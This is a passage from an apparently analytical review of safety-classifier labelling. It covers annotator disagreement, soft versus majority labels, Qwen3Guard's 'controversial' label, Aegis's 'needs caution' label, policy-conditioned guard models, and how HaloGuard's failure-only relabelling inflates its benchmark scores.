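where $k$ of $N$ annotators chose the label. Three votes out of three become 0.8, and six out of six become 0.875, so a small panel can no longer produce complete certainty. The formula also pulls plain cases towards 0.5, including those on which nobody would ever disagree.

Careless votes are a harder problem, because soft labels preserve them along with sincere ones. If one answer in ten is a coin toss, a text that every attentive annotator considers unsafe gets an average soft label of 0.95. A majority vote of five would label it "unsafe" 99.9% of the time. Majority voting is therefore the better method for handling slips, though it does the most damage when annotators sincerely disagree.

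In the datasets that allow a check, random slips seem to cause the smaller part of the disagreement. When Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators labeled 96 comments a second time, they gave the same answer 93.4% of the time. If slips caused all of the changed answers, they would split the votes on about 10% of otherwise unanimous comments, but the annotators were divided on 34%. HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. On posts at the boundary between hate speech and offensive language, the highlights of pairs who chose different labels overlapped about as much as those of pairs who chose the same label. The annotators who disagreed had evidently read the same words and placed the boundary differently, though the overlap can't show whether their values differed or only their reading of the categories.

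Builders can also remove unreliable annotators before calculating the shares, as the TikTok study did with two people. Bisharat and colleagues chose not to, arguing that filtering imposes a view of whose judgements are valid.

Even careful votes depend on how the question is asked. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers, both by rating each answer separately and by choosing the better one. The items with strong disagreement in one format overlapped only about 25% with those in the other. Each item had just two annotators, and that noise would lower the overlap even if the same items were disputed in both formats. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a vote share as a fixed property of the text.

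### A filter must still decide

A filter must either block a message or allow it. Gordon and colleagues argued in 2021 that even a model that reproduces the votes perfectly must lead to a single decision, and that when the votes split 60–40, at least 40% of people will disagree with that decision.

Knowing the share can nevertheless change which decision is best. If wrongly blocking a message costs $c_b$ and wrongly allowing one costs $c_a$, the expected cost is lower when the filter blocks every message whose probability of being unsafe is above

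$$t = \frac{c_b}{c_b + c_a}$$

An operator who considers a missed harm four times as bad as a wrongful block should set the threshold at 0.2, while one who considers the wrongful block four times as bad should set it at 0.8. If the model's prediction for a message is 0.6, the first operator would block it and the second would allow it. A model trained on majority labels might give the same message 0.97, and both operators would then block it. Setting thresholds this way treats the share of annotators who object as the probability that the message is unsafe, which is itself a choice about how to count people's views.

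Another option is to send disputed messages to human moderators. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) trains a model to predict annotator disagreement alongside toxicity, partly for this purpose. The Instagram results suggest that using disagreement to choose which comments to send may help only slightly. When the 30% of comments with the least confident predictions went to moderators, the model classified 77.0% of the rest correctly. Also using the annotators' actual disagreement, which wouldn't be available to a deployed system, raised this only to 77.2%. Bisharat and colleagues therefore recommend choosing comments for review by the model's confidence and showing moderators the predicted vote shares, though they haven't tested whether this improves moderators' decisions.

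A single predicted share also doesn't show who is on each side. In HS-Brexit, three Muslim immigrants to Britain and three other people labelled every tweet. Whenever the two groups were completely opposed, the immigrants saw hate speech and the others didn't, but the soft label for such a tweet is 0.5. Bisharat and colleagues found a similar limit in an irony dataset. Training on vote shares brought the model closer to both men's and women's judgements, but it still matched women's less well, by about the same margin as before.

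In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) proposed making the choice between groups explicit. Their system predicts how individual annotators would vote, and the developer specifies which kinds of people make up the jury whose verdict counts. For the HS-Brexit tweets, a developer could give the people targeted by the hate speech more seats than a random sample would. The method requires a record of who cast each vote, which many datasets don't keep, and the developer still has to justify who is on the jury.

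## Qwen3Guard: adding a third label for disputed content

A classifier trained on soft labels outputs a probability, and its operator has to choose a threshold. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, simplifies this choice by labeling each text "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and letting the operator decide whether to block the controversial texts.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives two reasons for the extra label. Public safety datasets follow different policies, so a guard model with only two labels will look too strict on some benchmarks and too lenient on others. Companies that deploy guard models also differ in what content they tolerate.

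"Unsafe" content is harmful in most settings, while the harm in "controversial" content depends on context or policy. The model's instructions reserve "controversial" for user requests that contain nothing prohibited but that someone could misuse. The question about how the sister might hide self-harm fits that description well. An operator can count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

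### How the Qwen Team made the label

The training set has 1.19 million examples. People labelled some of them and several Qwen language models labelled the rest. Neither source supplied many controversial cases, so the researchers had to find them another way.

The researchers split the data into two halves. On the first half they trained two models, using a different mix of safe and unsafe examples for each, so that one flagged more than the other. Both models then labelled the second half. The researchers gave each example the label both models had chosen, or "controversial" if the labels differed. They then swapped the halves and repeated this, so no model labelled examples it had trained on. Finally, they used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to correct labelling errors.

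The report contradicts itself about how the mix of safe and unsafe training examples affects a model's strictness. It first says that doubling the safe examples made a model more permissive, but then says that the strict model was trained on extra safe examples and the loose model on extra unsafe ones.

The first statement is the one to expect. Suppose a share $p$ of texts like a given one are unsafe in a balanced training set. If the researchers multiply the number of unsafe examples by $w$ relative to the safe ones, the share becomes

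$$p' = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags the text when $p'$ is above 0.5, which happens when $p$ is above $1/(1+w)$. Doubling the safe examples makes $w$ equal to 0.5 and raises the cut-off for $p$ to 0.67, while doubling the unsafe examples lowers it to 0.33. The report has probably swapped the two descriptions. If the swap is only in the text, it wouldn't affect the data, because the controversial examples are those on which the two models conflict, regardless of which model has which name.

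With these ratios, "controversial" would cover every text with a $p$ between 0.33 and 0.67. More extreme ratios would widen that range. The Qwen Team chose its ratios by checking how strict and how permissive the models became on a validation set, so the number of texts labeled controversial depends on that choice as well as on the content.

### Disagreement between models

Qwen3Guard's third label marks texts that two models classified differently. The models were trained on similar data and differ mainly in how readily they flag text, so the marked texts are close to a classifier's boundary, but people may or may not disagree about them.

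If all the annotators read "enable" the same way, both models would learn that reading and give the sister question the same label, even if another team would have labelled it differently. Conversely, a harmless request in unusual wording could be labelled "controversial" because the training set contained few similar requests.

The studies of Arabic and Instagram comments give some reason to doubt that Qwen3Guard can identify disputed texts, since their models could barely predict which comments people would dispute. Researchers could test this directly by running Qwen3Guard on DICES and PluriHarms and checking whether the texts it calls controversial are the ones that divided the raters.

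### Strict and permissive benchmarks

The Qwen Team trained its 4-billion-parameter model with and without the label to measure the label's effect. The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100, on seven English benchmarks of user prompts. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | Without the label | Controversial = unsafe | Controversial = safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
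| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

On prompts, the model with the third label scores slightly lower on average than the one without it when either mode is used for every benchmark. Choosing the better mode for each benchmark raises its average to 89.4, so the whole gain comes from switching modes.

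The scores also show how each benchmark treats the disputed texts. F1 equals $2T/(F+U)$, where $T$ is the number of correct flags, $F$ the number of flagged texts and $U$ the number of unsafe texts. Switching from loose to strict adds $n$ flagged texts, and the gold labels call a share $s$ of these unsafe:

$$F1_{\text{strict}} = \frac{2T + 2sn}{F + U + n}$$

This is a weighted average of the loose F1 and $2s$. On ToxicChat, F1 drops from 0.809 to 0.662, so $2s$ must be below 0.662, and fewer than 34% of the disputed prompts are labeled unsafe. The same bound holds for OpenAI Moderation. On Aegis, F1 rises from 0.753 to 0.909, so more than 45% of the disputed prompts are labeled unsafe.

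The Qwen Team attribute the pattern to policy and describe Aegis as the stricter benchmark, but prevalence could produce the same pattern. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts 362 harmful prompts out of 2,853 in ToxicChat (13%) and 233 out of 359 in Aegis (65%). If both benchmarks followed the same policy and differed only in their share of harmful prompts, then by the formula for $p'$, a kind of prompt that is unsafe half the time in a balanced set would be unsafe 13% of the time in ToxicChat and 65% in Aegis. Both figures are within the bounds above.

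The written rules are better evidence that the policies differ. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) treats profanity, requests for personal information and help with obtaining drugs as harms. The OpenAI Moderation data has eight categories, covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm and sexual content, and none is meant for those three. The swing in F1 doesn't measure how much the policies differ, and mistaken gold labels could add to the swing.

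Guard models with only two labels show a similar reversal. WildGuard-7B outscores ShieldGemma-9B on Aegis, 89.4 to 70.3, but trails it on OpenAI Moderation, 72.1 to 82.1.

The Qwen Team found larger inconsistencies in benchmarks of prompts than in benchmarks of responses. They suggest that some builders allow a borderline question because the chatbot may still answer it safely, while others want to block it before the chatbot answers. Under the first approach, the question about the sister is safe and only a response listing hiding places would be a violation.

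### The average of 90.0

The Qwen Team report an average F1 of 90.0 on English prompts for their largest model, with 8 billion parameters. They disclose that this figure uses the better mode for each benchmark. Recalculating the averages with the same mode for every benchmark changes the ranking.

| Guard model | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, better mode per benchmark | 90.0 | 83.9 |
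| Qwen3Guard-8B, always strict | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, always loose | 86.3 | 82.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| WildGuard-7B | 85.8 | 79.9 |

On English prompts, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B beats both fixed modes by a little less than one point, so Qwen3Guard's lead there depends on the choice of mode. On responses, Qwen3Guard leads in either mode. It also leads on a multilingual set of prompts, where strict mode was better in every language and averaged 85.0, compared with 80.9 for PolyGuard-Qwen-7B.

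Choosing a mode is legitimate if the operator does it before seeing the test results. A company can pick the mode that fits its policy, either by reading the rules or by trying both modes on a separate sample of labelled messages, and then measure performance on new messages. The average of 90.0 is an estimate of what operators would get if they always picked the right mode.

Choosing the wrong mode can greatly lower F1. On the multilingual set, the 8B model's F1 for Arabic prompts was 88.4 in strict mode and 43.5 in loose mode.

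A fair comparison would also adjust the other models for each benchmark. Many guard models produce a probability, so researchers could set a threshold for each benchmark, again using a separate sample. Some of Qwen3Guard's advantage might then disappear.

Operators can also use different modes for different harm categories. Qwen3Guard outputs a category along with its verdict, so a company could block controversial content about self-harm and allow controversial content about politics. The published averages don't show how well this would work, since they are based on using one mode for all the categories in a benchmark.

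### "Needs caution" in Aegis

Before Qwen3Guard, Aegis had a middle label that people assigned. Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA had 12 annotators label about 26,000 prompts and conversations. The annotators chose "needs caution" when a text had too little context to judge or they weren't sure whether it was toxic. The guidelines give the example "Off-course you want to hurt me!" The label appears 3,461 times in the dataset's category counts, more often than any single harm category.

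"Needs caution" records one person's doubt, which is different from disagreement between people. If two annotators are sure that the sister question is unsafe and a third is sure that it is safe, none of them will choose that label. The researchers' rules for their guard models also extend the label to text that is "unethical or immoral in general", so some of the items may be mild violations that nobody was unsure about.

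Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of Llama Guard on this data. They changed the "needs caution" label to "unsafe" to train the defensive version and to "safe" to train the permissive one. The table compares their F1 scores and areas under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). AUPRC depends on how a model ranks the texts, not on the cutoff it uses between "safe" and "unsafe".

| Test set | AUPRC, defensive | AUPRC, permissive | F1, defensive | F1, permissive |
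|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| ToxicChat | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Aegis | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The two models rank texts almost equally well, but their F1 scores differ because they flag different numbers of texts. In this experiment, relabelling the doubtful items mainly shifted the threshold for flagging a text.

The conversion matters at least as much when it changes the test labels. The Aegis test set has 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 labeled "needs caution". A classifier that flags exactly the 639 unsafe items has an F1 of 1 if "needs caution" counts as safe, but 0.90 if it counts as unsafe. The baseline of flagging everything also changes, from an F1 of 0.70 under the first conversion to 0.79 under the second.

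Later researchers have converted the "needs caution" label in different ways. *Aegis2.0* describes giving annotators of the successor dataset the same option, then taking a majority vote between "safe" and "unsafe", so that every doubtful item gets one of those two labels. Hsu and colleagues counted "needs caution" as harmful in the Aegis prompts, which they call the conservative choice. Their guard model for Taiwanese Mandarin scored an F1 of 0.83 on these prompts, but flagging all 359 of them would have scored 0.79. Some of the strictness that the Qwen Team see in Aegis may likewise come from how researchers converted the label rather than from the annotators.

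*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; separate from the PolyGuard-Qwen-7B model) tested both Aegis models on rules from more than 150 real policies, including those of social networks, employers and bar associations. The defensive model had the higher F1 in all 12 areas, but in the law area it caught only 36% of violations, compared with 16% for the permissive model.

A strictness setting can't do much about a gap like that. A classifier that wasn't trained on a rule against forging legal documents may label such a request safe with high confidence, because forgery isn't a milder form of violence or hate speech. The same applies to a request for drugs, which is unsafe under one policy and outside the scope of another. A middle label helps when policies draw the line at different points on the same scale, but when they prohibit different things, the classifier needs to be given the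 policy.

### Giving the classifier the policy

Llama Guard's input already included a list of categories in 2023, but a model given the same list throughout training can learn the right answers without using it. Newer guard models train on many policies. When two datasets label the same text differently, a classifier given only the text has to average the labels, but one that is also given each dataset's policy can learn both.

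Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), who work at the gaming platform Roblox, take this approach in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. Content about dating, for example, might suit a service for adults but not one for children. They trained their model on more than 384,000 examples and kept each dataset's own labels and categories, whereas GuardZoo uses merged ones.

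*Aegis2.0* tested a guard model on four categories missing from its training policy, with encouraging early results. F1 was 0.72 for financial advice, 0.88 for legal advice, 0.90 for medical advice and 0.70 for sexual or otherwise unsuitable image requests. Adding 1,080 training dialogues with rules about permitted topics raised these scores to 0.75, 0.89, 0.94 and 0.77. The test prompts were synthetic, generated either to violate a guideline or to comply with it, so they probably include few boundary cases.

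A model can score well on a new policy without using it, because most policies prohibit many of the same things. A harder test keeps the content fixed and changes the policy. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had annotators label one set of images under five policies. The share labeled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. Guard models trained on a single policy did much worse under unfamiliar ones, and some stopped following basic instructions.

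*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) scores such cases in pairs. Each pair tests the model on one image under two policies that require different labels, and the model gets credit only if it is right under both. A model that ignores the policy will get one of the two right, so its accuracy will be 50% but its pair score will be zero.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) applied two similar tests to text. The first deleted only the rules a text violated, which should change the verdict from unsafe to safe. The second reordered the rules, which should not change the verdict. DynaGuard-8B is a guard model built to take policies as input, while Qwen3-4B is a general language model that can reason step by step before it answers.

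| Model | F1 with the full policy | Verdict correctly becomes "safe" | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, new orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9 | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 55.1 | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6 | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

The specialised model did worst on both tests. Some of its failures on the first test may be correct answers, because categories often overlap and one of the remaining rules might also cover the text. But all three models faced this problem. Qwen3-4B with reasoning had almost the same F1 as DynaGuard under the full policy and correctly changed its verdict more than twice as often.

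The policy still affects the models' output. When the researchers removed every rule, F1 fell below 6 for all three models because they labeled nearly everything safe. DynaGuard seems to use the presence of a policy as a cue to check for harm, then to rely heavily on its training to decide which content is harmful.

Li, Zhao and Xiao trained their own model on lists of rules that varied between examples, and required it to name the rule behind each "unsafe" verdict. It averaged 84.5% accuracy on benchmarks that resemble its training data.

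Transfer to unfamiliar kinds of policy is harder. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policy texts from one benchmark's training set raised the model's score on that benchmark's test set from 64.8 to 70.3 but hardly changed its scores on two other benchmarks.

### What a run-time policy can settle

If a classifier reliably followed the policy it was given, organisations would not need to agree on a boundary. A counselling service for teenagers could treat information on concealing self-harm as always unsafe, while a forum for carers could allow it. Benchmark builders could test a model under both rules. The information would not need a "controversial" label merely because the two organisations differ.

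Run-time policies move the conflict over values from the annotators to whoever writes the policy, but disagreement within an organisation would remain. If the carers are divided over whether the forum should answer the question about the sister, somebody still has to choose the rule, and the classifier will apply it to the people who objected.

Ambiguous wording, such as "enable" in a self-harm rule, also remains a problem, but it becomes easier to fix. The policy's writers can change the sentence, run the classifier on past disputes and see which verdicts change, without training a new model. Operational failures take a new form, since a model can overlook a rule or give it too much weight because it is near the top of the list.

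People who label test data for these classifiers face the same ambiguities. The strictest of the five policies that Piao and colleagues used forbids images of physical intimacy but permits art that shows couples in "a modest, non-physical embrace". The gold label for a picture of a couple embracing is "unsafe", but an equally careful annotator could have labeled it "safe" under the same rule.

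## WildGuardMix and HaloGuard: relabelling the benchmarks

When a guard model and a gold label disagree, the label may be wrong. Two projects from 2026 looked for mislabelled examples in widely used safety data. One had people relabel difficult prompts without seeing the old labels, and the other reviewed the apparent failures of one guard model. Both changed many labels, but the counts depend on which examples each project chose and which policy it applied.

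### Relabelling 1,275 difficult prompts

WildGuardMix is a dataset of harmless and harmful prompts to chatbots. Many are adversarial, meaning they disguise what the user wants, for example as part of a story. According to *Trust The Typical* (2026), GPT-4 labelled the training prompts and people labelled the test prompts. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues relabelled part of the training set to create the AIMS dataset.

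They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English training prompts, using the original labels, and averaged the classifiers' predictions for the rest. They then chose prompts with a predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of these were adversarial.

Six university students labelled the prompts. For each one, they wrote a sentence about what the user wanted, then rated the prompt "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" or "completely harmful". They had WildGuard's category definitions but couldn't see the old labels or each other's answers. The researchers removed 11% of the annotations, mostly because a student had flagged the prompt as nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous. That left 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

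After the researchers merged the four ratings into "safe" and "harmful", the new labels matched the old ones for 72.5% of the prompts. Labels changed from safe to harmful for 15.2% and from harmful to safe for 12.3%. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among other prompts (7.0%).

Probably less than a quarter of WildGuardMix is mislabelled, because the relabelled prompts were presumably harder than most. The classifiers had learned from WildGuardMix labels, so they were unsure mainly where similar prompts had different labels or where the wording gave few clues. If 5% of the dataset were this difficult and relabelling changed 2% of the rest, it would change about 3% of the whole. The result doesn't apply to the WildGuardMix test set, which researchers use to score guard models, because people labelled that set.

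Even for the difficult prompts, 27.5% is not an error rate, because the students who relabelled them also disagreed with each other. Where two or more students labelled the same prompt, their Cohen's kappa was 0.55. If between 50% and 60% of their labels were "harmful", two students agreed about 78% of the time. The old labels matched the new ones only slightly less often, 72.5% of the time. For 1,050 of the 1,275 prompts, the new label is one student's opinion, and where it differs from the old label, another student might well have restored the old one.

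Ferrao and colleagues justify merging the four-point scale into two categories by pointing out that most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. But "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are also neighbours, and merging puts them in different categories.

### What the stated intent added

One AIMS prompt casts the chatbot as a sharpshooter called Raven in a dystopian future, then asks how to hit targets in a video game. The student wrote that the user wanted tips on aiming in a game, and rated the prompt completely safe. A sentence like this makes the label easier to check, and when two people disagree about a prompt, comparing their sentences can show whether they understood the request differently or agreed on what it meant but judged it differently.

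The students' descriptions of intent also helped in training. Ferrao and colleagues trained a guard model on explanations written by a larger model. They varied the annotations but kept the prompts and training method fixed. With the original labels, the guard model had an average F1 of 0.800 on held-out data. Using the students' labels raised this to 0.811, and adding their descriptions raised it to 0.822.

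These gains are small. For another of their guard models, which scored 0.818, the 95% confidence interval was 0.807 to 0.830. The gains may still be real, because comparing models on the same test items gives a more precise difference than two separate intervals suggest. But they are gains in agreement with other benchmarks' labels, which can also be wrong.

Asking the students for the user's intent may also have affected their labels. They had to describe the user's goal and leave out any adversarial framing. Someone who had just reduced a long story to the request inside it might give the story less weight when rating the harm. This could partly explain why so many adversarial prompts went from safe to harmful. Researchers could test this by having a second group rate the same prompts without writing anything first.

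### HaloGuard's review of its own failures

HaloGuard is a pair of small guard models, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, that screen users' prompts. Its developer, Astroware AI, wrote a detailed safety policy, which it calls a constitution, and had language models generate training examples from it. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the company reports an average F1 of 0.909 for the smaller model on seven benchmarks. The best competing model, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, scored 0.870.

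The company then reviewed 1,420 cases in which HaloGuard's verdict differed from the benchmark's label. It judged 731 (51.5%) to be mislabelled, 648 (45.6%) to be errors by the model, and 41 (2.9%) to be controversial.

The company judged the label wrong in 77% of the misses, where HaloGuard had passed a prompt labelled harmful, but in only 3% of the false alarms. Those percentages imply about 930 misses and 490 false alarms, so about 716 of the 731 corrections changed a label from harmful to safe. In AIMS, fewer than half of the changes were from harmful to safe.

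Astroware corrected the mislabelled cases and recalculated its scores, leaving the controversial cases as failures.

| Model and labels | F1 | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 0.8B, original labels | 0.909 | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| HaloGuard 0.8B, corrected labels | 0.953 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| HaloGuard 4B, original labels | 0.921 | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| HaloGuard 4B, corrected labels | 0.959 | 2.6% | 3.4% |

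The figures for the larger model are less certain because the company elsewhere gives the model's original rates as 4.7% for false alarms and 7.7% for misses.

Astroware doesn't say in *HaloGuard 1.0* whether the adjudicators were people or language models, how many reviewed each case, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which verdict was HaloGuard's. The adjudicators applied HaloGuard's constitution rather than the policies behind the benchmarks.

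The company also corrected only its own scores. It gives "Tell me a joke about men" as an example of a prompt that a benchmark mislabels as harmful. A rival that classified this prompt as harmless is still marked wrong, so it would be unfair to compare HaloGuard's corrected 0.953 with PolyGuard's uncorrected 0.870.

### Why correcting only the failures flatters a model

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, each with a clear right answer. A model gets 90% of them right, and 10% of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's errors.

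| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 810 | 90 |
| Model wrong | 90 | 10 |

The model matches the label on 820 items. Both are right on 810 of these and wrong on the other 10. The model's measured accuracy is therefore 82%, although its true accuracy is 90%. Half of its 180 apparent failures are label errors.

If researchers review the failures and correct those 90 labels, measured accuracy rises to 91%, one point too high. The extra point comes from the 10 items on which the model made the same mistake as the label. These count as successes, so nobody reviews them. In general,

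$$A_{\text{corrected}} = A_{\text{true}} + P(\text{model and label both wrong})$$

The last term is small when the model's errors are independent of the errors in the labels, but a model trained on similar labels is likely to repeat their mistakes. In the table, the model's true accuracy stays at 90% and the share of wrong labels stays at 10%, while the number of mistakes the model shares with the labels varies.

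| Items on which both are wrong | Measured accuracy | Apparent failures | Accuracy after correcting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 180 | 91% |
| 50 | 90% | 100 | 95% |
| 100 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, the model has learned every mistake in the labels, and a review of its failures would find nothing to correct.

Astroware calls its corrected scores a conservative lower bound, because it didn't review every failure and gave the model no credit for controversial cases. The scores would be a lower bound only if HaloGuard's apparent successes contained no label errors. If the benchmarks overlabel harmless jokes as harmful, as the company argues, then HaloGuard has probably flagged some of those jokes. These flags currently count as correct detections, but a full review would reclassify them as false alarms.

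HaloGuard may also have learned how the benchmarks tend to label certain kinds of prompt. Its developers used 49,550 WildGuard records and about 30,000 from the Aegis 2.0 training set as style references and difficult examples, and both datasets have test sets among the seven benchmarks. The company states that this material never defined the policy and that it used no test items. That would rule out memorised answers, but the model could still have learned labelling patterns from the training records.

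Researchers can estimate the hidden errors by reviewing a random sample of the apparent successes. In the example with 50 shared mistakes, about 5.6% of the 900 apparent successes have a wrong label, so a sample of 200 would contain about 11 wrong labels. Reviewers should not see the label or the model's verdict, since either could influence them.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect standard and investigate only the samples on which the two disagree. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a review of laboratory practice, lists this "discrepant testing" as a source of bias. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports the results of investigating the disagreements but does not use them to recalculate the test's performance. Astroware did publish corrected scores, but it put the original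 scores next to them.

### Label errors, scores and rankings

Apparent failures always contain a higher proportion of label errors than the dataset as a whole, provided the model is right more often than not on the mislabelled items. Half of the failures in the example were label errors, but only a tenth of all labels were wrong. The 51.5% in HaloGuard's review is therefore weak evidence of how many benchmark labels are wrong overall.

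Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs that has been relabelled since its release. According to the newer labels, 11.1% of the original labels in its 50,000-image validation set were wrong. The share was 28% among images that one well-known classifier got wrong, and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in a group got wrong.

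A benchmark made of such failures can therefore contain many wrong labels. For example, ImageNet-Hard collects images that an earlier model misclassified. Guo found that 32% of its images from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. When he rescored models on all of the ImageNet images using newer labels, the best model's accuracy changed by only 1.0 point, and the confidence interval included zero. Accuracy can change this little despite so many wrong labels because rescoring every image removes credit for wrong answers as well as adding credit for right ones. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

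Corrections can reorder a ranking much more than that. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of a benchmark for programs that turn questions into database queries, then retested 16 of them. On average, 16.4 answers per program went from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. Reviewing only the answers marked wrong would have missed the second group, about a third of the changes. The programs moved an average of five places in the ranking, and some moved nine.

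Database queries usually have a more definite right answer than safety labels, so these numbers may not apply here. But correcting safety labels could also change rankings, because permissive guard models gain more than strict ones if most corrections change "harmful" to "safe". Rescoring every guard model on corrected versions of the seven benchmarks could therefore reorder the whole ranking, and HaloGuard might not keep its lead.

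### Mistakes and other readings of the policy

The example with 1,000 items assumed that each item has one right answer. For boundary cases, somebody has to choose the policy first.

A label is clearly wrong if it contradicts the policy the benchmark's annotators were supposed to apply. If it contradicts only the reviewer's policy, the benchmark and the reviewer have drawn the boundary in different places. Many of HaloGuard's "mislabels" could be of this second kind. Astroware's examples include requests for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", a comedy routine about women, and advice in Spanish on how to "stalk" Facebook photos. The company considers the last request safe because looking at public photos isn't illegal, but it could reasonably count as unsafe under a policy against harassment.

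One prompt in AIMS asks for an insult for someone with a hairy back, and the annotator rated it completely harmful under WildGuard's definitions. Someone who applied that standard to the paraphrases of "I hate you" might well have kept the benchmark's label.

HaloGuard's constitution is also narrower by design than some benchmark policies. Astroware explains that a crude insult aimed at the chatbot is safe under its rules because it doesn't ask for help with anything harmful, whereas the Aegis rules count profanity as a harm. If a reviewer applies the narrower policy to a benchmark built on the broader one, the model's misses will look like label errors and its false alarms will look like real mistakes. The split between 77% and 3% fits this explanation, but it also fits Astroware's explanation that cautious annotators label too many doubtful prompts harmful.

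HaloGuard's review classed only 41 of the 1,420 failures (2.9%) as controversial, which is another reason for caution. Two AIMS students disagreed on roughly 22% of the prompts they both labelled. The AIMS prompts were chosen for their difficulty, so they should produce more disagreement, but a guard model's failures should also include many difficult prompts. A second team reviewing the same failures independently would probably have disputed more than 41.

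AIMS offers better evidence of actual mistakes because its annotators used WildGuard's definitions and couldn't see the old labels. Its main weakness is that most prompts had only one new annotator. A review that kept both conditions but had several reviewers per item could better separate mistakes from boundary cases. It would count a label as a mistake if nearly all reviewers rejected it, and as a boundary case if they were split.

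### Safety-Flag: keeping each benchmark's meaning

Researchers can also keep each benchmark's own definition of "unsafe" and report the results separately, instead of correcting the benchmarks to fit one policy. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) did this for seven benchmarks. It took about 200 items from each, roughly half of them harmful, and asked every model the same question: should this content be flagged?

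The seven labels mean different things. BeaverTails labels describe a question and answer together. In WildGuard, "flag" means that a prompt is harmful. In ToxiGen, it means that people rated a statement about a social group at least 4 out of 5 for toxicity, and in the Ethics benchmark, it means that an action is immoral. Hu kept these meanings and standardised only the question and the scoring method.

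To check the conversion, he had two language models from different companies relabel 150 items without seeing the labels. Their kappas with the converted labels were 0.89 and 0.87 overall. On the 25 Aegis items, they were only 0.68 and 0.61, with each model differing from the converted labels on four or five items, while the two models had a kappa of 0.91 with each other. The models seem to share a standard that differs from the one behind the Aegis labels, which is consistent with Aegis's unusually broad policy. Their agreement doesn't show that the Aegis labels are wrong, because neither model was applying the Aegis rules.

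Keeping the definitions separate makes some failures easier to interpret. The guard model ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of the harmful items on average, including most of those in BeaverTails. Its policy covers only four types of harm, so many of the misses are outside its scope. If its developers reviewed these misses against their own policy, as Astroware did, they could call most of them mislabelled, but a company that wants to block all 14 BeaverTails harms would still count them as misses.

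Separate error rates are informative for the same reason. Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, flagged 85% of the harmless items, while another, OLMo-2-7B, missed 54% of the harmful ones. A single accuracy score would not show this difference. The rates also depend on the question format. When Hu replaced the letters with "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo's miss rate on Ethics fell from 80% to 2% and its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. Researchers should therefore check that a failure persists when the format changes before attributing it to the labels or the model.

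Safety-Flag still publishes an overall ranking of models by their average across the benchmarks. The order of the five ranked models stayed the same when Hu left out any one benchmark, so no single benchmark's definition determined it. But the average doesn't reflect a policy that anyone uses, so an operator would do better to look at the benchmark closest to its own rules.

### What image-and-text labels measure

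Even a correct label makes a poor test if a model can predict it without judging safety. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) looked for such shortcuts in six benchmarks that combine an image with a user's request. In one pair of examples, the user asks for the best camera settings to photograph moving trains. The image in the safe version shows a rail yard from above, while in the unsafe version the photographer is standing on the track.

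They tested whether the labels could be predicted from only the image file, only the request, or only what the image shows. In the chat part of a benchmark called MSSBench, a rule that called an image unsafe if its longest side was over 640 pixels got 82.3% of the labels right. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better, with 88.4%. The rule works because the benchmark's builders took safe images from an existing photo collection and unsafe ones from the web.

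The models didn't necessarily use image size. When the researchers gave every image the same dimensions, the two open models that were best at telling safe from unsafe scenes did almost as well as before. But a score of 82% can't show whether a model recognises danger.

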